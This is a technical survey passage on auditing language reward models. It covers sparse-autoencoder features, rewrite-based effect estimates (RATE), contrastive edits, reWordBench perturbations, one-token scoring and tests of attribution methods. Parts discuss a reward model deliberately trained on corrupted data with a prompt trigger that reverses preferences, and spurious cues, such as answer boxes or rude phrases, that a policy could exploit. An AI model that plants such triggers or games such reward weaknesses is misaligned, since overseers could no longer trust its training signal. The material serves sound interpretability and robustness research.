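*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to existing reward models. It starts with pairs of responses that a model ranks correctly and makes edits that reverse the model's preference but would not change a person's. The edits are paraphrases, added remarks about a response's quality, and, for one model trained on deliberately corrupted data, a trigger in the prompt. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, paraphrasing reversed 31% to 53% of the initially correct preferences across four reward models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

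The study takes vectors from layer 12, rewrites them as 16,384 autoencoder features, and averages each feature over the tokens of a response. It then computes how much each feature differs between the two responses in a pair. A feature is unstable if edits that preserve the pair's meaning change this difference a lot on average. To test whether such features stand out, the study trains a classifier to distinguish edited pairs from the originals and compares it with one that uses the raw vectors.

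| Edit (harmlessness data) | Accuracy with raw vectors | Accuracy with autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, four models | 51–56% | 92–95% |
| Added remark, four models | 69–79% | 94–98% |
| Trigger, one model | 54% | 93% |

Sparsity may not be the only reason for the large gap. The autoencoder applies a non-linear step to each token before averaging, so a feature that fires strongly on one word still shows up in the average. Averaging raw vectors can blur such a signal. The study's other baselines, a linear classifier and a linear compression of the raw vectors, don't separate the effect of sparsity from that of the non-linear step. A baseline that uses random features with a non-linear step would be a useful comparison.

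The classifier may also recognise edited text in general. Its training data contain originals and edits that reversed the preference, but no edits that left it unchanged, so training did not require the classifier to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. What it learned carries over only partly to edits it had not seen. For one Skywork model, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when a different language model wrote the paraphrases, and from 93.9% to 83.1% when the added remarks were unfamiliar.

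Attempts to correct the scores are better evidence about causes, because they intervene on the features. One method, feature steering, suppresses the 200 features whose activity rises most after the edits. The other, residual correction, leaves the reward model unchanged and adds to the score a learned amount calculated from all the features. The table gives the share of reversed preferences each method restored and the share of originally correct preferences it kept. Both figures matter, because random scores would restore half of the reversed preferences but also reverse half of the correct ones.

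| Edit (harmlessness data) | Steering: restored | Steering: kept | Correction: restored | Correction: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, four models | 26–44% | 77–92% | 21–65% | 85–98% |
| Added remark, four models | 25–61% | 75–91% | 81–100% | 87–96% |
| Trigger, one model | 95% | 96% | 21% | 98% |

On questions about common misconceptions, residual correction did better with paraphrases, restoring 52% to 82%.

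To test whether the selected features cause the reversals, the researchers suppressed 200 randomly chosen features in the corrupted model as a control and compared the results with those from suppressing the selected features.

| Edit (corrupted model) | Selected features: restored | Random features: restored |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 95.1% | 14.1% |
| Added remark | 50.4% | 27.0% |
| Paraphrase | 35.4% | 34.8% |

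The selected features clearly play a part in the reversal for the trigger and, to a lesser extent, for the added remarks. For paraphrases, the choice of features made almost no difference, even though the classifier had recognised paraphrased pairs with 92.7% accuracy on the same model. So features can reliably reveal an edit without causing the preference to reverse.

Random suppression may restore preferences partly because steering first replaces the model's vector with the autoencoder's imperfect copy. On one Skywork model, steering against paraphrases lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%, while residual correction, which does not change the vector, kept it at 83.0%. Xie and Al-Moubayed separate out the damage caused by copying by comparing every intervention with the unedited copy. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports no such comparison.

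The study also traces the features back to individual words. For steering, a token's attribution is the total strength of the suppressed features at that token. For residual correction, it is the size of the token's part in the learned adjustment. Neither is an attribution of the reward score itself. In the examples shown, which cover all four models, both methods pick out the added remarks and the trigger. This is encouraging but not surprising, because the researchers selected or weighted the features using edits of the same kind. They don't report how often the methods find the right words.

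For paraphrases, the attributions spread over the response with no dominant token. This may be accurate, since a paraphrase changes many words and each change may shift several features slightly. But a reader can't tell from the heat map whether a single rewording reversed the preference, or which one.

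## Measuring a reward model's responses by rewriting the text

When neither a heat map nor the model's internal features show which rewording reversed a preference, an auditor can change one property of a response, such as its tone, and compute the score again. Michaud and colleagues used hand-made mazes to test gridworld rewards this way. Text is harder to edit than a maze because changing a paragraph's tone means changing several words, which may also change other properties.

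### Why comparing averages misleads

One can avoid editing altogether by sorting existing responses into those that have the property and those that lack it, then comparing their average scores. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, call this the naive method:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} R(x_i,y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} R(x_i,y_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is 1 if response $y_i$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the two groups.

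The result includes the effect of every other difference between the groups. Suppose a reward model gives each response 5 points and subtracts 2 if it contains typos, and thanking the user has no effect on the score. Half of the test responses thank the user, and 60% of these contain typos, compared with 10% of the rest. The average score is 3.8 with thanks and 4.8 without, so the naive estimate is that thanking the user lowers the score by 1 point. If an otherwise identical reward model adds 1 point for thanks, both averages are 4.8, and the naive estimate is that thanks have no effect. Collecting more responses of the same kind would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

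Conditional Shapley values likewise credited an unused reference list because it occurred together with something the model did use. With language reward models, the naive method's two groups of responses usually answer different prompts, so any difference between the groups' average prompt offsets also affects the result.

### The average treatment effect and the single rewrite

Reber and colleagues define the quantity they want as an average treatment effect, a term from the statistics of medical trials. The property plays the part of the treatment:

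$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

$X$ is a prompt, $Y(1)$ is a response that has the property, and $Y(0)$ is an otherwise identical response without it. Both answer the same prompt, so the prompt offset cancels.

The data contain only one version of each response, so the researchers had GPT-4o, a language model, write the other. They told it to change only the property, but it changed other things too. In particular, it nearly always corrected typos, whichever property it was supposed to change.

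In the example, the first reward model gives a score of 3 to a response with thanks and typos. The rewriter removes the thanks but also corrects the typos, which raises the score to 5. Thanks therefore appears to have an effect of −2, but the whole difference comes from the typos. Of the responses that thank the user, 60% have typos, so the average error for this group is −1.2. For the other responses, the rewriter adds thanks to each one and corrects typos in 10% of them, for an average error of +0.2. The two groups are the same size, so the overall estimate is −0.5 when the true effect is zero.

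### The second rewrite

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) removes this error by discarding the original response's score. The rewriter changes the property, then changes it back, and RATE compares the scores of the two rewrites. In the example, neither rewrite has typos, and only the second has thanks. Both score 5, so the difference is correctly zero.

Write $\text{Re}(y, w)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that sets the property to $w$. The procedure has four steps:

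1. Label each response in the data as having the property or lacking it.
2. Rewrite each response to reverse the property, then rewrite the result to restore it.
3. Subtract the score of the rewritten version without the property from the score of the rewritten version with it:

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(x,\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if the original has the property} \\ R(x,\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if it lacks it} \end{cases}$$

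4. Average these differences within each group, then combine the two averages in proportion to the sizes of the groups.

The effect can also be averaged separately over responses that have the property and responses that don't. The first average measures how much reward responses would lose without the property, and the second how much the others would gain with it. Reber and colleagues found that the two can differ substantially, so an auditor should decide whether removing or adding the property matters for the audit. The table compares the estimates in the example.

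| | Model that ignores thanks | Model that adds 1 point for thanks |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0 | 1 |
| Naive method | −1 | 0 |
| One rewrite | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two rewrites | 0 | 1 |

The proof that the errors cancel needs two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, it is equally likely to correct typos when it adds thanks and when it removes them. The second is that the score is the sum of two parts, one for the property and everything the rewriter leaves alone, and one for the things it may change by accident. The accidental part then has the same average in both rewritten versions and drops out of the difference. Under these assumptions, the estimate is right on average, and its typical error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of responses.

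### When the errors do not cancel

In the same example, an assumption fails if the rewriter corrects typos when it adds thanks but leaves them when it removes thanks. A response with thanks and typos then scores 3 after the first rewrite and 5 after the second, an error of +2. Responses that began without thanks produce no error, because the first rewrite has already corrected their typos. RATE gives an overall effect of 0.6, even though thanks don't affect the model's scores.

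Now suppose that the rewriter still corrects every typo, but the reward model adds its point for thanks only when the response has no typos, so the score is no longer a sum of separate parts. Since 35% of the responses contain typos, the true average effect of thanks is 0.65. RATE compares only typo-free rewrites, so its estimate is 1. An auditor might prefer that estimate, because a policy built from a modern language model makes few typos, but it is the effect of thanks in rewritten text rather than in the original data.

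Some rewrites in the published RATE samples have side effects that depend on the direction of the rewrite. One response listed what a degree in criminal justice is able to provide. The rewriter made it more negative by changing "able" to "unable", and ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the positive claim, and the score rose to 0.109. RATE counts the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites as an effect of tone, although the content also changed. Rewriting twice can't remove this error, because the two rewrites change the claim in opposite directions.

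Another sample had a negative label although it called bouillabaisse a great example of a seafood soup. It scored 0.100, and its positive rewrite scored 0.102. The second rewrite, meant to restore the original tone, called the soup disappointing and scored 0.051. The estimated effect for this sample is 0.002 with a single rewrite and 0.052 with RATE. Reber and colleagues describe a similar problem with neutral questions, which have no tone to reverse. They recommend reading the rewrites and using only data for which the property is well defined, but acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective.

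### Tests of RATE

To test whether the second rewrite helps in practice, the researchers needed properties with known effects. They measured how starting with a vowel affects a film review's score from a reward model called FsfairX, expecting an effect of about zero. They then added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6 with typos in 30% of its words, and −5.6 after each rewrite. As they increased the proportion of words with typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while RATE's stayed near zero.

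Another test replaced the reward model with a classifier that judges whether a review is positive, and measured the effect of length. The researchers selected over 9,000 reviews, varying the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%. As this share rose, the naive estimate changed a lot, the single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate hardly changed. In a third test, RATE's estimate of the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores also stayed nearly constant as the researchers varied how often helpful responses were complex.

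These tests give good evidence that correlations in the test data don't affect RATE's estimates. They give weaker evidence that RATE correctly estimates the size of nonzero effects, because the true effect of helpfulness was unknown and the third test could check only that the estimate was stable.

For three commonly used reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long responses may largely come from naive measurement. They also compared FsfairX with a newer model whose developers had tried to remove several of its biases, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, the improvement was smaller than it first appeared, and the newer model may penalise complexity.

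The conclusion about length depends on how the rewriter lengthens a response. People's longer answers often contain more information, but a rewriter told to change nothing else may add only words. The naive method would then measure the combined effect of the extra words and information, while RATE would measure mainly the effect of the extra words. A policy in training can lengthen its responses with or without adding information.

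An average can also hide large effects that cancel. If a joke adds 2 points to the score in casual conversations and subtracts 2 in medical advice, the average effect is zero in data with equal numbers of each, but a policy would still learn when to joke. Separate estimates for different kinds of prompt would show this. Because RATE measures only effects on the score, Reber and colleagues say it isn't clear how those effects carry over to a language model trained on that score.

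### Edits that flip a preference and edits that do not

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) compare the effect of an edit with the gap between two actual responses. They start with a prompt and two responses, then edit either the one the reward model prefers to make it worse or the other to make it better. They call the edited response a counterfactual if it reverses the model's preference when compared with the other, unedited response, and a semifactual if it doesn't.

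Suppose the preferred response scores 3 and the other scores 1. Making the preferred response vaguer lowers its score to 1.5, and making it rude lowers its score to 0.5. The vague version is a semifactual and the rude one is a counterfactual.

GPT-4o first picks out the words in a response that relate to an attribute, then rewrites the response around those words. Each response has 15 altered versions, one for each attribute: avoiding an answer, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity and verbosity.

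The tests used 150 comparisons from each of three datasets and three reward models of 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters. The table gives the share of comparisons in which at least one alteration of each response flipped the preference, and the share in which at least one alteration of each response left it unchanged. The other methods were an older text-editing program and GPT-4o making random edits.

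| Dataset | Flips found for both responses | Best result of the other methods | Non-flips found for both responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69% | 26% | 90% |
| Helpfulness | 80% | 21% | 74% |
| HelpSteer2 | 33% | 4% | 84% |

Part of the advantage over the other methods comes from the design, because only Jiang and colleagues tell the rewriter in which direction to change the response. Their rewrites were also closer in meaning to the originals, so the flips are more informative about how the model behaves near the original text.

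Counting how often edits to each attribute flip a preference gives a profile of the reward model. On the harmlessness data, one of the three models was most sensitive to edits of the preferred response that concerned harmlessness, avoiding an answer, sensitivity and neutrality. This fits its training, since it was the only one of the three trained on that dataset. A single comparison can also reveal differences between models. Two of them preferred a response that declined to look up the owner of a phone number. The one without harmlessness training reversed this preference after edits to appropriateness, sensitivity, relevance, assertiveness and informativeness, whereas the other reversed it only after edits to sensitivity and informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model with harmlessness training made the same choice on a more trustworthy basis.

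The attribute labels are less precise than these profiles suggest. GPT-4o is instructed to make the response better or worse overall as well as on the named attribute, and the method has no second rewrite to cancel side effects. In an example about betting on dog fights, GPT-4o altered the rejected response for appropriateness, correctness, harmlessness, neutrality and relevance, and each time the new version argued against the betting. The method records these as changes to five different attributes, although the edits share much of their content.

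A change in score can matter even when it produces a semifactual, though Jiang and colleagues treat the attributes behind semifactuals as only weakly relevant to the preference. A semifactual preserves the outcome of only one comparison, whereas a prompt offset preserves them all. The vague response that fell from 3 to 1.5 still beats a response that scores 1, but it would now lose to one that scores 2. The size of the change also matters to a policy that trains on the scores. With two equally likely responses and a penalty of $\beta = 1$, the best policy would produce the original response 88% of the time, but the vague version only 62%.

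The researchers acknowledge another limitation of the category, which is that it includes both edits that move the score towards the other response's score without passing it and edits that move the score the opposite way, such as an attempt to make the preferred response worse that raises its score. They also note that rewriting is not guaranteed to flip a given comparison, and that the rewriter is not closely linked to the reward model.

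Some of the method's most useful findings are edits that raise a score when they should lower it. In the dog-fight example, one model gave the preferred response a higher score after GPT-4o made it disrespectful. The researchers then compared 110 responses like "What do you mean?" with versions that included "the hell". The three smaller models scored the rude version higher 75%, 51% and 56% of the time. Two models with 8 billion parameters did so 30% and 15% of the time. The comparison is direct because the original and edited responses answer the same prompt, and a policy could produce either one.

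Wehner and colleagues apply the same idea to games by building counterfactual trajectories for the burning-building gridworld, but their method doesn't sort these trajectories by whether they reverse a choice. If the original and counterfactual trajectories end in different states, part of the difference in reward may come from potential shaping.

### Changes that should make no difference

A reward model should give about the same score to two texts that mean the same thing. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the inputs of RewardBench in 28 ways that keep either the meaning or the correct ranking of the two responses. Some changes are mechanical, such as putting ten quotation marks around the text or spaces around punctuation. Some imitate ordinary noise, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and others target code, mathematics or safety. They tested ten leading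 models. Seven give scores, and three are language models that name the better response.

Accuracy fell for models of every type and size, in many cases to below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the models that give scores, the one most accurate on the original texts was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 changes. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution puts its answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. Scores dropped for correct solutions and rose for incorrect ones, which suggests that the models had been rewarding the box as well as the mathematics.

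Some changes moved the scores a great deal but hardly affected accuracy. Whether this is harmless depends on which part of the input changed. If someone adds a sentence to the prompt and both scores fall by 2, the change is a prompt offset. If someone puts quotation marks around both responses and their scores fall from 4 and 3 to 2 and 1, the ranking also stays the same. But a policy can put quotation marks around one response and not another. The better response with quotation marks scores 2 and the worse one without them scores 3, so the policy would learn to avoid quotation marks, even if that means giving a worse answer. Comparing an edited response with an unedited one reveals this effect, which is hidden when both are edited the same way.

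Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase by penalizing the squared difference between the two scores. The table compares this model's accuracy with that of a model trained without the penalty.

| Category | Standard: original texts | Standard: altered texts | With penalty: original texts | With penalty: altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
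| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty improved accuracy on altered texts in three categories, although the training used only paraphrases and most of the alterations were not paraphrases. In the safety category, accuracy drops less only because it started lower. Later work has used the benchmark to evaluate other training methods, including the one in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). The noisier alterations don't always preserve the meaning exactly, so some of the drop in accuracy may be reasonable.

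### Removing the question and changing its numbers

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that estimate whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. They measured how much the score changed when they removed the question, swapped it for another or replaced its numbers with random ones. They also removed parts of the solution.

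Removing the question changed the scores least, swapping it for another changed them more, and changing its numbers changed them most, particularly for simple word problems. To test whether this affects which solution is chosen, the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of 16 candidates. Across four sets of problems, the language model got 64.4% right without this selection, 66.5% with it, and 66.1% when the reward model selected without seeing the question. Selection added little in either case, which limits how much the question could have contributed.

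Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a text is coherent and understand little of the problem. The experiment with altered numbers suggests a more moderate conclusion. Changing the numbers in the question makes a correct solution wrong, so a good reward model should score it lower. The models could do well without the question because a solution usually includes the numbers and a description of the calculation, which makes much of the question redundant.

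The question is therefore like one of the two apologies. An attribution method that removes the question would give it a value near zero, while a method that replaces it with a contradictory question would give it a large value.

### Scoring every one-word response

Rewriting tests only the properties that somebody thinks of. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this limit in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* by scoring every possible one-token response, which requires no rewriter or baseline. They gave the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" to ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and computed each model's score for every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for some models and 256,000 for others.

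Models from the same developer gave very different results. A 2-billion-parameter model ranked "LOVE" and "felicity" highest and slurs and words for violent crimes lowest. A 3-billion-parameter model ranked "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mainly to fragments of computer code, though "homosexuals" scored lower than almost all of them. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data, so the models learn to give the words themselves low scores.

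They also changed the prompt to ask for the best thing ever and the worst thing ever. Many tokens scored badly under both prompts, so the scores for "worst" were not simply the scores for "best" in reverse. On average, the models distinguished more finely between positive words when the prompt asked for the best thing. They also distinguished more finely between negative words when it asked for the worst, but only five of the ten models showed this second pattern.

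Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, which the researchers compare to people's preference for familiar things. Positive words are also more common in English, so the researchers repeated the analysis while controlling for sentiment. The number of models with a clear frequency effect fell from ten to two for "best" and from eight to five for "greatest", but rose from seven to eight for "worst". For the positive prompts, frequency alone explains much less than it appeared to in the first analysis.

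The human data for comparison came from a website whose visitors made 1.8 million choices between pairs drawn from some 7,500 things, people and concepts. The rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau$, averaged 0.29 between the models and the visitors and 0.55 between pairs of models. If there are no ties, two rankings with these correlations order roughly 65% and 78% of pairs the same way, respectively. "Black people" ranked about 200th among the visitors and about 6,600th on average among the models. The visitors were not a representative sample and answered a slightly different question, but a gap this large is still reason for concern.

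One-word scores cover only a tiny part of what a policy can write, and a policy that starts from an ordinary language model will almost never answer with a fragment of code, whatever its score. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how these scores interact with the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They extended the search to longer responses with a program that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the best single token scored 4.56, while the program found a three-token response (two asterisks, the word "LIFE" and a full stop) that scored 9.45.

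## How to test an attribution, and what training gains do not show

A heat map of gradients takes much less compute than editing a text many times and scoring each version, but it is useful only if it predicts how those edits would change the score. Researchers have designed several tests for this, mostly for classifiers, and a misleading heat map can pass any of them. Reward models need two further checks because the usual tests rarely distinguish a change in the score from a change in what a policy learns.

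### Randomising the weights

A trained model's weights contain everything it has learned. If someone replaces them with random numbers and the heat map for an input stays the same, the heat map can't have depended on what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues turned this into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomise all the weights at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in just one layer, and compare the new heat maps with the original. In their example, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so it must change when the weights do.

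According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced heat maps that did not depend on the model's parameters. A companion test involves shuffling the labels in the training data and training a new model, which should produce a different heat map. For a reward model, shuffling the labels would mean choosing the preferred response in each training pair at random.

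Failing this test is good evidence against a method, but passing it shows little. Integrated gradients gave each of the two apologies 0.5, even though deleting just one doesn't change the reward. The method still passes, because those scores would change with the weights. An attribution that comes from a prompt offset also passes, because the offset depends on the weights too.

The result also depends on the set-up. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, for integrated gradients on an image classifier, the rank correlation with the original heat map dropped to about zero once the last layer was randomized. A reward model would probably behave the same way, because its last layer is one long vector $w$, and a random vector of that length almost certainly points in a direction unrelated to $w$. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency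 Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also varies with the data. On that paper's own tasks, both ordinary gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

Replacing $w$ with $-w$ reverses every preference of the reward model but doesn't change the sizes of the gradients. A heat map that shows only the size of each gradient attribution therefore looks the same for both models, so a tester should compare signed attributions.

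### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes inputs one at a time, from the largest attribution to the smallest, and plots the score after each removal. A smaller area under the curve is better, because it means the score fell early. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds inputs in the same order, so a larger area is better.

Suppose the response with two apologies $a$ and $b$ also contains a correct date $c$ worth 0.4 points, so that $r = \min(1, a+b) + 0.4c$. Integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), which ranks each apology above the date. Removing one input at a time gives (0, 0, 0.4), which ranks the date first.

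| Inputs removed | Score in the order $a, b, c$ | Score in the order $c, a, b$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| One | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Two | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Three | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Integrated gradients scores better on the deletion test, even though removing the input it ranks highest has no effect. It also scores better on the insertion test, by 2.7 to 2.5. A method gets a good area score by giving high ranks to inputs whose joint removal matters, so the score can hide errors about single edits.

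Reward scores have no natural zero, which complicates averaging the curves over many responses. If a tester divides each curve by its starting score, the areas per step become 0.60 and 0.64. Adding 10 to every score changes no preference, but the areas become 0.950 and 0.956, and the gap between them nearly disappears. Dividing by the difference between the starting score and the score after full deletion avoids this.

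### Removing inputs and retraining

A half-deleted text is also unlike anything in the training data. Madsen and colleagues cite Hooker and colleagues (2019) for this objection, which Hooker and colleagues addressed with ROAR (remove and retrain). The tester removes the highest-ranked share of inputs from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls no further than after removing inputs at random, the attributions do not identify the information the task requires.

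For a reward model, ROAR would measure accuracy on pairs of responses. One advantage is that a prompt word that only moves the offset can't affect this accuracy. But the retrained model may not work the way the original did. In the earlier example, every response had both a citation and a reference list or neither, and the reward model used only the citation, so a correct heat map highlights the citation. When the tester removes it and retrains, the new model can use the reference list and be just as accurate, and the heat map fails the test despite being correct.

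Gaps in the text can also reveal what was removed. If a method removes an apology from the start of every response that has one, the new model can learn that a gap at the start means an apology. Accuracy then stays high, and a correct attribution again appears to have failed. The test also requires a separate training run for each fraction of inputs removed, which takes a lot of compute for a model with billions of parameters.

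### Planting a cue

In all these tests, nobody knows what the correct heat map looks like. One way around this is to build a model for which the answer is known. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used images containing a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The heat maps it tested highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network.

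For a reward model, a tester could add the phrase "in short" to the preferred response in most of the training pairs, then see whether the trained model's heat maps highlight it. The tester should first confirm that adding the phrase raises the score. If the model never learned the cue, a heat map that doesn't highlight it is correct. The cue must also be able to affect preferences, which rules out a prompt word unrelated to which response wins. The trigger that token attributions located in a corrupted reward model was a suitable cue because it reversed preferences.

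A single strong phrase that acts alone is about the easiest cue for an attribution method to find, so finding it doesn't show that the method would find a weak or redundant cue. Including the phrase twice in a response, when the model rewards it only once, would directly test whether the method finds redundant cues.

### Adding a known offset or potential

A prompt offset or a potential can produce a large attribution without affecting the policy. A tester can check whether a method is susceptible to this mistake by adding a known offset, such as 3 points to every score when the prompt contains "please", and recomputing the attributions.

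With single-token removal, the attribution of "please" should rise by exactly 3 for one response's score and stay the same for the difference between two responses. If the attributions for the difference change, the calculation has an error, such as a different baseline for each response. The method is working correctly if the attributions for a single score change, but its heat maps then can't be read as a guide to what the policy will learn.

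Testing a gradient method requires an added term that is differentiable. A rule that checks for a word has no gradient with respect to the word's embedding, so the attributions would stay the same and the method would seem immune to the change. The tester can instead add the inner product between the embedding and a fixed vector, scaled so that replacing the word with the baseline lowers the reward by 3 points.

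In a game, the tester would add a potential that depends on one visible object, such as the coloured tile in the chain of states. The tile's attribution for a single transition should change by a predictable amount, but its attribution for the difference in return between two complete sequences from the same start should not change.

For removal or integrated gradients, the results follow from algebra, so the check mainly catches programming mistakes. It is more informative for methods that rescale attributions or keep only some of them. For example, LIME's penalty on complicated explanations can limit how many words it reports, so an offset on a prompt word may make LIME leave out a response word. The check shows how an offset would change the heat map, but not how large an offset the reward model already has.

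### Counting the replacements that change the ranking

The other check follows from how people use reward models. It compares the scores of $n$ responses to one prompt before and after a highlighted token is replaced, to see whether a different response comes first. A token in the prompt has to be replaced for all $n$ responses, but a token in one response has to be replaced only there.

In a made-up example, the prompt and the best response have 100 tokens in total, and the heat map highlights 20 of them. The tester replaces each token in turn and counts the score as moved if it changes by more than 0.1.

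| Result of replacing the token | Highlighted | Not highlighted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score does not move | 12 | 75 | 87 |
| Score moves, same response comes first | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Score moves, another response comes first | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Replacing a highlighted token moves the score in 8 of 20 cases, so the heat map's precision is 40%. It highlights 8 of the 13 tokens that move the score, so its recall is 62%. Highlighting 20 tokens at random would give 13% precision and 20% recall on average, so the heat map is clearly better than chance at finding tokens that move the score.

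Only 4 of the 13 tokens also change which response comes first. Measured against those 4, precision falls to 15% and recall rises to 75%. Of the five highlighted tokens that move the score without changing the winner, four might be prompt words that raise all the scores together. The fifth might be a word in the best response whose replacement lowers its score from 3.0 to 2.8, which is still above the runner-up's 2.5.

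With 16 responses and 30 of the 100 tokens in the prompt, the check takes 566 forward passes: 16 for the original scores, 480 for the prompt and 70 for the response. The result depends on the gap between the winner's score and the runner-up's. Adding responses tends to narrow that gap, so more tokens will change the winner. A policy in training also learns from the responses that don't win, so a tester should also count the pairs of responses whose order reverses. Replacing tokens one at a time still misses redundant ones.

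Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran a recall test of this kind on the language model's own answers to mathematics problems. They took 500 solutions, replaced a token with the model's second choice, and let the model finish the solution. A token was decisive if replacing it changed whether the answer was correct. Attributions from replacing tokens found the most decisive tokens, followed by attributions from gradients. Both did much better than the model's uncertainty about each token. The test is demanding because the attributions came from a different edit, which inserted a padding token in place of the original and left the rest of the solution unchanged. But Li and colleagues measured only recall, and they did not use a reward model.

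### Attributions as training rewards

Most tests of attributions on reward models are indirect. Researchers turn the attributions into rewards for individual tokens, train a policy on them, and report that it improves. They do this because a reward model gives one score to a response of several hundred tokens, and training is easier if the signal also shows which tokens contributed to that score.

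Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this with attention. They average the attention weights in the reward model's last layer over its heads and rescale them to sum to 1 over the response. Token $t$, with weight $\alpha_t$, then receives

$$\hat r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t\, r(x,y) \quad\text{plus}\quad (1-\beta)\,r(x,y)\ \text{at the last token}$$

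where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the score they spread out. They report faster and more stable training. *SCAR* (2025) uses Shapley values instead.

Koo and colleagues replaced the attention weights with SHAP or LIME attributions passed through a softmax. They also tried combinations, choosing each signal's weight with a search over 25 short training runs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness data and a 3-billion-parameter one on the UltraFeedback dataset. The win rate is the share of comparisons with the starting model that the trained policy won, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

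| Reward | Helpfulness: score | Helpfulness: win rate | UltraFeedback: score | UltraFeedback: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole score at the end | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME, weights searched | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |
| All three, weights searched | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% |

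This table gives no basis for ranking the attribution methods by faithfulness. Attention beats SHAP on two of the four measures and loses on the other two. SHAP alone does worse than the undivided score on UltraFeedback's win rate, but it has the best result on MT-Bench, a separate test of conversation (7.81 against 7.17). Koo and colleagues say they did not expect large improvements from the attributions alone, and they blame the poor result of the three-way combination on too short a search.

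The softmax can also penalise a token that raised the score. Suppose one token raises the score by 2 and another lowers it by 3, for a total of −1. The softmax gives the first token 99.3% of the weight, so multiplying by the total gives that token nearly all of the penalty. This may have been rare, since the average scores in the table are well above zero, but the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary.

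### A guarantee that also covers wrong splits

Chan and colleagues and Koo and colleagues both prove that a policy which is optimal for their token rewards is also optimal for the original score. Both present the token rewards as a form of potential shaping. The conclusion follows more simply from the totals. The weights sum to 1, so the rewards for a response add up to

$$\beta\, r(x,y)\sum_t \alpha_t + (1-\beta)\,r(x,y) = r(x,y)$$

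Dividing a response's reward differently among its tokens does not change the total. *RED* (2024) relies on the principle that two reward schemes with equal expected returns have the same optimal policies.

This argument holds even if the weights are wrong. The weights could be random numbers that sum to 1, or they could put everything on the least important word. If a response scores 2 only because of its first token, the split (0, 2) preserves the optimal policy just as well as (2, 0). Koo and colleagues' proof adds up the attributions token by token and would work for any list of numbers. The guarantee is therefore not evidence that the attributions are faithful.

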